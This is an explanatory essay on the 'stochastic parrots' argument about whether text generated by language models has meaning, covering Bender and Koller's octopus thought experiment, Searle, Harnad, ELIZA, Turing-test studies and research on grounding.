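# The "stochastic parrots" argument and the meaning of text generated by language models

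## What do language models do, and what do "form", "meaning" and "grounding" refer to?

The "stochastic parrots" argument is that language models don't mean anything by the text they generate, and that its coherence comes from the people who read it. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the argument in 2021 with her colleague there Angelina McMillan-Major and two AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They presented their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, that March at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Most of the paper deals with other problems with large models, such as energy use and bias in the training data, but the part about meaning made it famous. That part concerns whether generated text has meaning and, if so, where the meaning comes from, not whether the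 models are conscious.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", with illustrative probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

To generate text, a computer draws one of these words at random, weighted by the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The chance of getting "all the" from the original five words is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. The computer generates a whole essay in the same way, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.

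The probabilities come from training. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand, but a network predicts better if its parameters reflect them. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where a good predictor has to favor "2" and "Virginia Woolf". In another of their examples, "The professor said that", a network may come to favor "he" simply because the training text uses it more often there.

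### From the models of 2021 to those of 2026

Bender and colleagues name Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, models that did little besides predict text. By their figures, BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. The GPT models predict the next token. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and as Jurafsky and Martin note, people use models of its type to classify text, not to write it. The basic training of all three models used only text.

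Developers in 2026 still begin by training models to predict text, but this alone makes a poor assistant. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it generated another request, to explain the theory of gravity. This was a plausible continuation, since requests often come in lists, but it didn't answer the question. Developers therefore continue the training on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, which is still text prediction, and then add other types of training.

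Language models can also be trained on human ratings. People compare two responses to the same prompt (sometimes another model does this), and training makes the preferred response more probable. The preferred response is not always accurate. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a widely used dataset in which the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer includes the false statement that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies.

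Models are also trained on tasks with checkable answers. In a typical task, the model has to work out how many cups of birdseed Herman needs if he puts out one cup a day through December, January and February. The answer is 90, so a simple program can compare the model's final number with 90 and reward a match, without a person judging the response.

Many models are also trained on images. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe how this can work in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Developers train a network on a large collection of captioned pictures to predict whether a given picture and caption belong together. The network turns each into a long list of numbers, and after training, a picture and a fitting caption have similar lists.

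Finally, current models use tools. A model can generate a command, such as a web search or a calculation, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input as text. The content of a search result depends on what the search engine found, which the model's own probabilities don't determine, although one could say that the model still processes only text.

These changes affect which models the original argument covers. The argument rests on an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), a computational linguist at Saarland University. The paper defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. A model that has also trained on images or checked answers falls outside that definition, though people still call it a language model. The argument may therefore need further steps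 to succeed against a model of 2026, even if it succeeds against GPT-3.

### Form, standing meaning and communicative intent

Suppose someone says "It's cold in here" to a person sitting beside an open window. Bender and Koller have separate terms for three things in this event.

The form is the observable part of the sentence. Here it is a series of sounds. On a page it would be seventeen characters, counting the spaces, and in a computer it would be a sequence of bytes.

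The standing meaning, which linguists also call conventional meaning, is what the sentence means by the conventions of English, whoever uses it. Here, the sentence means only that the temperature around the speaker is low, and windows are not part of that meaning.

The communicative intent is what the speaker wants to get across, here probably a request to shut the window. A heating engineer could use the same sentence to report a fault, and a visitor to a wine cellar could use it as praise, but its standing meaning would stay the same. The speaker by the window could also have expressed the same intent by asking "Could you close that?", which has a different form and a different standing meaning.

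Bender and Koller express this in set notation. Let E be the set of expressions, S the set of standing meanings and I the set of communicative intents. A language such as English supplies a relation C ⊆ E × S, a set of pairs (e, s) that each link an expression to a standing meaning. A second relation, M ⊆ E × I, contains pairs (e, i) of an expression and an intent that people can use the expression to convey. Bender and Koller use "meaning" without a qualifier for M and "understanding" for getting from e to i.

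Conversation uses both relations. The speaker starts with an intent i and chooses an expression e whose standing meaning s suits the occasion. The listener recovers s from e, then infers i from s and what they know about the situation and the speaker. The listener may have to infer much of i in that last step. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon" for the camera. No dictionary entry for "Napoleon" lists the pose with one hand inside the coat, so the listener has to work it out.

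Intent is also separate from truth. Someone with a fever may say that a warm room is cold and mean it.

The claim that "generated text has no meaning" is therefore ambiguous. If a language model generates "It's cold in here", one could accept that the sentence has its usual sense in English and still deny that anyone meant anything by it. Much of the disagreement over the parrots argument depends on which of these two kinds of meaning people have in mind.

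### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The 2020 and 2021 papers continue an older debate about computers and symbols, and two texts from that debate come up often.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes a thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it. Searle follows the rules and passes symbols back, and in time his replies are as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of them. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing that he isn't doing, so running a program is not enough for understanding. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions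 about simple stories, for instance whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. A common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. People who favor the objection tend to find this reply unconvincing, because they don't accept that a system inside a man can understand only what the man does.

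Ten years later, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, which explains each unfamiliar string only with other unfamiliar strings. He considered this difficult for someone who already speaks another language and impossible for someone with no first language. Code-breakers do something similar with ancient scripts, but they can draw on a first language and their experience of the world. The symbol grounding problem is how the meaning of symbols could rest on something other than more symbols. Harnad also sketched a solution in which the basic symbols name categories that a system can pick out through its senses. A system that can reliably tell horses from mules and donkeys can connect the word "horse" to the animals it picks out, and can then build further terms from the ones it already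 has.

Harnad's problem is easily confused with Searle's because Harnad used Searle's room to illustrate it. Searle asks whether manipulating symbols could ever amount to understanding, and answers no. Harnad asks how symbols get connected to the things they stand for, and he expects that a machine could have such connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw much the same contrast and point out that solving Harnad's problem would not automatically solve Searle's. They argue that some language models do have internal states with a real connection to the world, but they leave open whether those models understand anything.

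"Grounding" has since acquired several meanings. Here it means a connection between expressions and something outside language. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a version close to Harnad's, in which many words get their meaning from our sensory and bodily experience of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five notions of grounding in the literature and argue that the central one is reference, meaning whether a word or an internal state picks out a thing in the world, however that comes about. In research on conversation, "grounding" means the way people check that they have understood each other, such as by asking "Which one?" when someone requests "the box" and there are two.

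The thing outside language doesn't have to be physical. Bender and Koller allow that people also communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. This point is relevant to program code.

### Programs and unit tests

A program is a text that a computer can carry out, and carrying it out is called execution. Here is a function, which is a piece of program with a name, in the language Python:

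```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

Given the numbers 2 and 5, the computer sets `a` to 2 and `b` to 5. It checks whether 2 is greater than 5. Since 2 isn't greater, the computer skips the rest of that line and returns 5.

Program semantics is what a program does when it runs. One way to describe it is as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, which here takes (2, 5) to 5, (7, 3) to 7, and so on for every pair of numbers. Another is to list the states the computer passes through, as in the paragraph above. Either way, the semantics is different from the text. If a programmer renamed `larger` to `smaller`, the new name would mislead human readers, but the outputs would stay the same. Replacing the last two lines with `return max(a, b)` would also change the text without changing the output for any pair of numbers.

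Bender and Koller use the input-output version when they discuss the programming language Java. They pair each program with the function it computes, just as they pair an English sentence with an intent. They add that the gap between standing meaning and what a speaker means matters less for programming languages, whose designers try to make them unambiguous.

Since a computer can execute a program, it can also check the result. This line does so:

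```python
assert larger(2, 5) == 5
```

The line `assert larger(2, 5) == 5` asserts that two expressions have the same value. The program stops with an error if they don't, and otherwise continues. The line is also a small unit test, which is code that runs other code on a given input and checks the result. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `>` in the function, `larger(2, 5)` would return 2 and the test would fail. But the test covers only one input, so a function that always returned `b` would also pass. Another test, such as `assert larger(7, 3) == 7`, would expose that mistake.

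## Why do Bender and her co-authors say that the reader supplies the coherence?

The argument about meaning takes up about a page of the 2021 paper, in a section titled "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder", and starts from a sample of text generated by GPT-3. Older language models predicted each word from only the last few, usually five or fewer, while GPT-3 could use much longer passages. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who were studying GPT-3 in connection with extremism, gave it an opening about a Russian mercenary group, and it continued with questions and answers. The answer about the leader of the Wagner group is eleven sentences long. It names Dmitry Utkin, describes him as a former Russian military intelligence officer born in 1971, and lists commands in Chechnya and Abkhazia and the leadership of units in Ukraine since 2014.

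This reads like an encyclopedia entry, but the reader has to connect the sentences by taking each "he" to be Utkin and the dates to be stages in one career. The answer also puts Utkin in the Russian parliament from 2016, when he was supposedly leading units in Ukraine and often traveling to Syria. A charitable reader might reconcile these claims by supposing that he was often absent from parliament. Bender and her colleagues call such text only "seemingly coherent". In their view, people find a text coherent by working out what its author believes and intends, and they think this kind of text has no author with beliefs or intentions.

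The model also contributes to the coherence. If someone shuffled the eleven sentences, phrases such as "After that" and "these two breakaway regions" would end up in the wrong places, and readers would struggle. So the claim is that readers imagine a person who is trying to tell them something, not that they would find any string of words coherent.

### Conversation as a joint activity

The paper's account of human communication comes largely from Herbert Clark, the psychologist who gave the Napoleon example. Clark sees conversation as something two people do together, like carrying a table. Each has intents and keeps track of what the other knows and believes. Both rely on common ground, the information they share and know they share.

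The 2021 paper doesn't cite the philosopher Paul Grice, but Bender does in the slides for a later talk, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2025). She cites him for the notion of standing meaning and adds that getting to it is only a first step. In a dialogue on one slide, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." Knowing English is enough for A to understand that B said it was raining. The recommendation is A's inference about what B intended, and B can correct it because the two are talking.

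A reader usually can't check in this way. Bender and her colleagues argue that readers still use the same skills to build a partial model of the author and of the common ground the author seems to assume. Suppose someone finds a note on a kitchen table that reads "Don't feed the cat, he's lying." They will gather that the writer lives with the cat, has already fed it and expects somebody to fall for its begging. None of this is part of the words' conventional meaning. If a language model had generated the note, the reader could draw the same conclusions about a writer who didn't exist.

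### What generated text lacks, according to the paper

Bender and colleagues say that generated text isn't grounded in an intent to communicate, in a model of the world or in a model of what the reader is thinking. The person who wrote the note about the cat had all three. They wanted to prevent a second breakfast, believed that the cat had eaten the first one, and expected the reader not to know. The paper argues that generated text can't have such a basis because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine has no ability to share thoughts.

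Taken literally, the statement about the training data looks false. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), reading the passage line by line in *🎯🦜*, points out that much of the text developers collect from the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with each other. Salvaggio answers that the data contain the form of those exchanges without the intent behind them. A forum post in a training set is a string of characters, with no separate record of what its writer hoped to achieve. This version of the premise is better, but it leaves open whether a system could work out the intent from enough text, a question Bender and Koller took up in 2020.

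The claim that the text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind now looks the weakest. Salvaggio finds it the hardest to accept, because developers now use human ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) also provides some evidence against it, from experiments with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given property off a model's internal activity. In six models from four families, the probes could read off what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, even when the message didn't state it. The models had acquired this in their basic training on text. In a conversation, the sender is also the reader of the reply, so these models do have some information about the reader's state of mind.

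However, the same experiments showed that models often fail to use this information and instead respond to the literal content of the message. The 2021 claim is about what the text is grounded in, so one could still defend the weaker claim that generated text doesn't reliably depend on a model of the reader. The result doesn't directly bear on communicative intent, because detecting what someone else wants is different from wanting to tell them something.

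### What "stochastic" adds

The passage ends by defining a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

The word "stochastic" matters because a system that draws each token by chance can produce sequences that were never in its training data, whereas an ordinary parrot repeats what it has heard. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for" continued with "all the" only about 34% of the time. After a few hundred such draws, the text is probably one that nobody has written before. A model's ability to generate new sentences is therefore no objection to the argument. Large models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including people's personal details, but Bender and colleagues treat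 this as a separate risk.

"Haphazardly" is too strong, since the Wagner answer stays on topic for eleven sentences. Chance isn't essential either, because software can remove the randomness by picking the most probable token every time, and the model then has no more communicative intent than before. The important part of the definition is "without any reference to meaning", and that claim needs an argument.

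### The argument in steps

Bender herself said in 2026 that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is not an argument, so the reasoning has to come from the passage around it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People find a text coherent by working out what its author believes and intends, with the help of context and common ground.
2. They tend to do this with any text in a language they know, however it came about.
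3. So they will tend to find generated text coherent and meaningful whether or not anyone meant anything by it. (From 1 and 2.)
4. A language model's training data contain only the form of language, and the model has no other way to take part in sharing thoughts.
5. So nothing on the producing side has a communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader. (From 4.)
6. If one side of a communication means nothing, any implicit meaning that the other side finds is an illusion.
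7. So the implicit meaning that readers find in generated text, and the coherence that depends on it, come from the readers. (From 3, 5 and 6.)

Steps 1 to 3 make a psychological claim, that readers find meaning whether or not it is there. Steps 4 and 5 make a semantic claim, that there is no meaning on the producing side. Bender and her co-authors move quickly between the two, but the second doesn't follow from the first. People see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, which is a good reason to distrust a fleeting impression of a face, but it doesn't show that any particular face is unreal.

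Some invented numbers make the point more exact. Suppose readers get an impression of meaning from 95% of the texts whose authors meant something, and from 90% of the texts by which nobody meant anything. By Bayes' rule, the impression should change a person's odds that somebody meant something by the text as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (0.95 / 0.90) ≈ odds beforehand × 1.06

Someone who started at 50% should move to about 51%. If both rates were 95%, the ratio would be 1 and the person should stay at 50%. The psychological claim can therefore show that the reader's impression is no evidence of meaning, but not that it is evidence against meaning. The person would need another reason to go below 50%, and the paper's reason is the statement about training data in step 4. If that statement is false, or doesn't apply to models with other kinds of training, the semantic claim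 loses its support even if every psychological experiment turns out as Bender would expect.

Step 6 also has to be read with the two kinds of meaning in mind. "He was born in 1971" has a conventional meaning in English, and a reader who understands it is not under an illusion. Bender and colleagues make the narrower claim that "the comprehension of the implicit meaning is an illusion", which covers what a reader takes somebody to be getting across. In the WHYY radio interview *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender counts both conventional meaning and communicative intent as meaning, and says that a language model has access only to "a shadow of the first one", because words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. People also dispute whether a text needs an author with intentions at all.

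### From ELIZA to GPT-4.5

The best-known evidence for the psychological claim comes from ELIZA, a program written long before GPT-3 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ELIZA could hold a typed conversation in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explains that the program looked for keywords in the user's sentence, then used rules linked to those keywords to take the sentence apart and put some of the pieces into a reply. Such a rule could turn "I am tired of my job" into "How long have you been tired of your job?" by moving the words after "I am" into a ready-made question and changing "my" to "your", and it would work the same way on a sentence that made no sense.

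Casting ELIZA as a therapist helped. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's later explanation that a psychiatrist can say "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco" without seeming ignorant, because the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* also cautions that this later account doesn't quite fit the title of the 1966 paper.

People reportedly credited ELIZA with humanlike qualities, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) described it much as the parrots paper does. He wrote that users who feel understood attribute background knowledge, insight and reasoning to their partner, but that these are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He added that users will defend the illusion only up to a point.

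The early reports are mostly anecdotes, but ELIZA has since taken part in controlled experiments. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a computer system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which of them was the human. If interrogators guessed at random, the system would win half the time. These are the results from 1,023 games:

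| System | Chosen as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like a slightly nerdy 19-year-old, with some slang, no periods at the ends of sentences and mostly fewer than five words per message. It doubled GPT-4.5's score. Leaving out periods doesn't give a text more meaning, so the higher score supports the view that a reader's impression of a person behind the text is poor evidence that the text has meaning.

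ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games against real people who were trying to appear human. Many interrogators chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to behave. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". They were judging ELIZA against a theory of how machines write, so they weren't simply gullible, even though the result looks like the ELIZA effect.

The gap between 23% and 73% also limits the psychological claim. Whatever tendency the interrogators had to see a person behind a text, they saw one far more often behind GPT-4.5's messages, so their judgments depended a good deal on what the system produced. In an earlier one-to-one version of the test, interrogators also mistook real people for machines about a third of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that they judged ELIZA to be human 22% of the time,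 GPT-4 54% and actual humans 67%.

### Reading text that supposedly comes from a machine

A Turing test measures whether people think a human wrote a text, but the parrots argument also concerns people who know a machine wrote it and still read it as a message. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) tested this with irony, which readers recognize by assuming that the speaker meant something other than the literal words.

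Their 59 participants, all native speakers of Mandarin, each read short dialogues, 40 of which had a reply that didn't fit literally. In one, a person says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The researchers had scripted all the replies, but they told 30 participants that the replies came from another person and 29 that they came from an AI companion. The participants then said how they understood each reply. The human group chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times. The AI group chose irony 634 times and misunderstanding 455 times.

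People in the AI group, who thought a machine had produced the reply, still read it as irony more often than not, treating it as a deliberate joke or jibe, as Bender and colleagues would predict. But the label made a considerable difference to how people read identical words. In recordings of brain activity, a response that researchers associate with reworking a literal reading into an intended one was weaker in the AI group (0.35 microvolts, against 0.62). So, contrary to the 2021 paper, readers don't treat every text alike "regardless of how it was generated". They take the source into account, and here that misled them, because the researchers had written the replies to be ironic.

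Another experiment bears more directly on coherence. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, and in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in that reasoning led to which. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed, it had depended on the missing one. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each with four candidate sentences, exactly one of which had affected the later sentence. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

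One question concerns a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the model's text includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gives the same distance, but removing it changed nothing, presumably because the original problem also gives the distance. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

The readers had put together a sensible account of how the reasoning went, often the same one, but it was usually wrong. This fits the psychological claim well, but it doesn't show that the text was incoherent, because the sentence about the distance logically supports the later one. The readers were wrong about how the model had produced the text. Levy and colleagues didn't run the same test on human reasoning, so it is unclear how much better readers would do there.

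### Don't people do the same?

Readers fill in the intentions behind a friend's letter just as they do with a chatbot's reply, and nobody concludes that the letter is meaningless. Bender accepts the comparison. The slide with the umbrella dialogue is about people, and its heading is "The meaning is not in the text". Weizenbaum went further and allowed that the impression of being understood may be illusory "even in real life".

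Bender and her co-authors can reply that when a person writes a text, a reader's guess about its meaning is right or wrong because the writer had something in mind. Someone might take the note about the cat as a joke from a person who has no cat, and the writer could say whether it was one. If a model generated the note, and Bender and her co-authors are right about models, the guess has nothing to be right or wrong about. One could ask the model what it meant and get a fluent answer, but they would regard the answer as more generated text. This reply explains the difference between the two cases, but it assumes that the model doesn't mean anything by its text. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who argues from the reader's habits alone, but it doesn't affect the argument from training data.

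A more popular objection is that people also recombine what they have heard. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Tyson reports in *LLM?* that Bender thinks Altman totally missed the point. Bender conceded to WHYY that people reuse each other's phrases, but said that they do so "because they're meaningful to us" and with communicative intent. Someone who tells an actor to "break a leg" didn't invent the phrase, but they use it to wish the actor luck, and would choose another if they thought the actor might take it badly.

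This answers the simplest form of the objection. A stochastic parrot, by definition, produces language without any reference to meaning, so recombining old phrases isn't enough to make someone a parrot. But a defender of Altman could say that wanting to wish someone luck also comes from learned patterns, and ask what a person has that a model couldn't acquire. Bender's reply assumes that people do have something of that kind. Bender also told WHYY that reducing people to their observable output devalues "what it means to be human". That may be a good reason to dislike the comparison, but it isn't evidence about what goes on in a model.

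### Why it mattered to the authors

Bender and colleagues were mainly worried about harm. Readers assume that a text expresses the intent of some person or group "who have accountability for what is said", but there may be no such person or group behind generated text. An extremist group could fill a message board with generated posts and make a recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. Machine translation carries a similar risk, because readers may mistake the software's words for the author's. Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" on Facebook in Arabic. The translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

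## Can a system that has seen only text learn what the text means?

The argument in the 2021 paper depends on the claim that a language model can't learn what people mean from data that contain only form. Bender and Koller had defended this claim a year earlier. A model trained only on text receives an enormous number of expressions but no intents, so its data include none of the pairs that make up M, the relation they call meaning. Bender and Koller conclude that the model has "a priori no way to learn meaning". By "a priori" they mean that this follows from the kind of data it receives, however large or capable the model is.

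People often infer things that their data leave out. Suppose a statistician has a record of how many ice creams a child ate on each day of a year, but no record of the weather. The numbers may well show that there are two kinds of day, and that days of the same kind tend to come in runs. They won't show that one kind is hot and the other cold. The statistician has found a pattern that matches the weather, but would need other evidence, such as thermometer readings from a few of the days, to tell what the two kinds of day are.

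More text doesn't always help. English texts contain many facts about left and right, such as that most people write with the right hand and that the heart sits slightly to the left. But people in an exact mirror image of our world would write the same texts. A system could therefore learn everything in these texts about left and right and still be unable to tell which side of a room is the left. Bender and Koller are right about a case like this, but it is harder to say how much of meaning works the same way.

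### The octopus

Their best-known illustration involves two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable between them. It has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Will A notice?

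Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk. If A writes that the sunset was lovely, "Yes, I watched it too" is a good reply, even from an animal that has never seen a sunset. People exchange messages like these mainly for company, so a reply only has to fit the conversation. A system can therefore chat fluently without knowing what the words refer to.

Next, A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't follow the instructions even if it had the materials. But B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be pleased. According to Bender and Koller, A alone gives the reply its meaning. A year later, Bender and her co-authors said the same about readers of GPT-3's text.

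Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that the octopus fails here, because useful advice requires connecting the words to actual sticks and bears. They acknowledge that it also requires ingenuity. Someone who has handled sticks all their life might not know how to fight a bear with them, so a useless reply wouldn't show whether the octopus lacked the connection or the ingenuity.

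### Java programs and photographs of dogs

Two further thought experiments depend less on ingenuity. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and then has to give the output of a program. The code comes without any record of what happened when somebody ran it. Bender and Koller say that this record is what the model needs, because the meaning of a program lies in how its outputs depend on its inputs. (They concede elsewhere in the paper that unit tests in the code would supply some of it.)

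In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of photographs without captions. Then it gets a picture of dogs and has to say how many are jumping. It may have learned to tell dogs from trees and to use the word "dog" differently from "tree", but its training never connected the word with the animal or showed what any writer was referring to. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair and say that this is their point. It is unfair because that connection is missing, and captions would supply it but more text alone wouldn't.

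### An illustration or a test?

In the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael, a researcher in language technology, reads the octopus story as an illustration of what the octopus lacks, not as a diagnostic test or a prediction about what language models will never do. Michael quotes a comment by Bender that the point isn't really whether the octopus could fool A.

The octopus thought experiment would have serious problems as a test. A receives only text, so the octopus can pass by sending the right text, and it isn't obvious why it couldn't learn to do that from text alone. Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" would also be almost impossible to refute, because if a model passes one test, a defender can always say that the test wasn't sensitive enough.

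Failures are hard to interpret too. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency and some simple arithmetic, and it did badly at both. But GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, which doesn't always contain correct answers. Michael compares this with an experiment on BERT, whose top suggestion for completing "A robin is not a" was "robin". This shows that BERT wasn't picking words to make a true statement. But it had only learned to pick likely words, so it may still have had the relevant information about robins.

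GPT-3 did better. The blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from it and, after some work on the prompts, reasonable advice about the bear. Michael wasn't impressed by the advice, because GPT-3's training text almost certainly included guidance on dealing with wild animals, and the model may have roughly reproduced it. But Bender and Koller had in mind an emergency unlike anything the octopus had come across.

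### Would the octopus have to memorize everything?

Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text would give the octopus a suitable reply to every message, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies.

People don't learn addition by memorizing every sum, and a neural network doesn't have to either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) in which a network learned addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network got the sums in its training data right and did badly on others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it did well on both. The researchers examined its calculations and found that it had replaced the memorized answers with a procedure, which placed the numbers around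 a circle and added by moving along it.

So generalizing does get around the problem of infinity. The circle's structure also clearly mirrors the arithmetic, though nothing connects it to clocks or to any objects that people count.

A defender could make the weaker claim that a system with only text will sometimes generalize wrongly. Michael points out that people tend to mention unusual things more than ordinary ones. They write about black sheep, and "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". A person can correct for this by looking at pigs, but the octopus would have to use other text, such as veterinary manuals. That would probably work for pigs, but the octopus can't run an experiment to settle a question that the texts leave open.

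### How much contact is enough?

Michael also imagines an octopus that has worked out where every color word lies on several scales, such as light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words refer to. It then climbs ashore, and A shows it something light, something dark, something warm and so on. It should now be able to pick out lavender things, although nobody has shown it one. Michael says it learned the meaning of "lavender" "partly underwater, and partly on land."

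Bender accepted in the same discussion that a small "toe hold" combined with the patterns in language could, in principle, let a system learn a lot. If the octopus learned part of the meaning underwater, then text can teach some meaning, and the dispute becomes how much contact a system needs to learn the rest.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a survey of research on this question, suggests that a system may need very little beyond text to learn what words mean. In one experiment, Aho and colleagues represented words and pictures as lists of numbers and gave a simulated learner some words already paired with pictures. They then showed it two new words and two new pictures, and it chose the pairing that made the similarities among the words best match those among the pictures. If "zebra" is closer to "horse" than to "boat" among the words, then the zebra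 picture should be closer to the horse picture than to the boat picture. The learner chose correctly around 80% of the time with about 21 known pairs and around 90% with 83, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Schnaus and colleagues went further and gave their system no matched pairs of pictures and words. It had to match them only by comparing similarities among the pictures with similarities among the words. On a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, it was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

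That is close to Bender and Koller's photograph case, and it counts against their claim that text contains no information about what people are referring to in the world. If it contained none, the matching would have been no more accurate than chance. But the task was much easier than counting jumping dogs, since it already supplied the ten categories, and the system still needed the photographs. They connected it to the world, and the similarities between their structure and that of the text let it extend the connection to words. Ramidi and Scharp also caution that the match between words and pictures may come from researchers' methods, or from people having produced both the texts and the photographs, so it may reflect how people see the world more than the world itself.

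### A limit on reading words without context

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, approach the octopus's problem mathematically. They measure uncertainty about what a speaker means in bits, written H, and divide it into two parts:

H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words)

On the left is the uncertainty of someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is what remains when they also know the context, and the second is how much the context helps. If N is the number of possible meanings, the probability p of getting the right one from the words alone has to satisfy

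p ≤ 1 − [H(meaning | words) − H₂(p)] / log₂(N − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. Suppose that "It's cold in here" is equally likely to be a request to shut a window, a report of broken heating or praise for a wine cellar. Then H is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, N − 1 is 2, and only p = 1/3 satisfies the inequality. No amount of training improves on a one-in-three guess, but a look at the room would settle the matter.

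The experiments agree with the theory. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the context makes it clear. In a set of roughly 905,000 lines from television subtitles, about 20% had a dropped pronoun. The researchers ran each line through a language model and trained a small network to recover the intended pronoun from the model's internal activity. The theoretical ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", got 85%, and none of the six models did much better.

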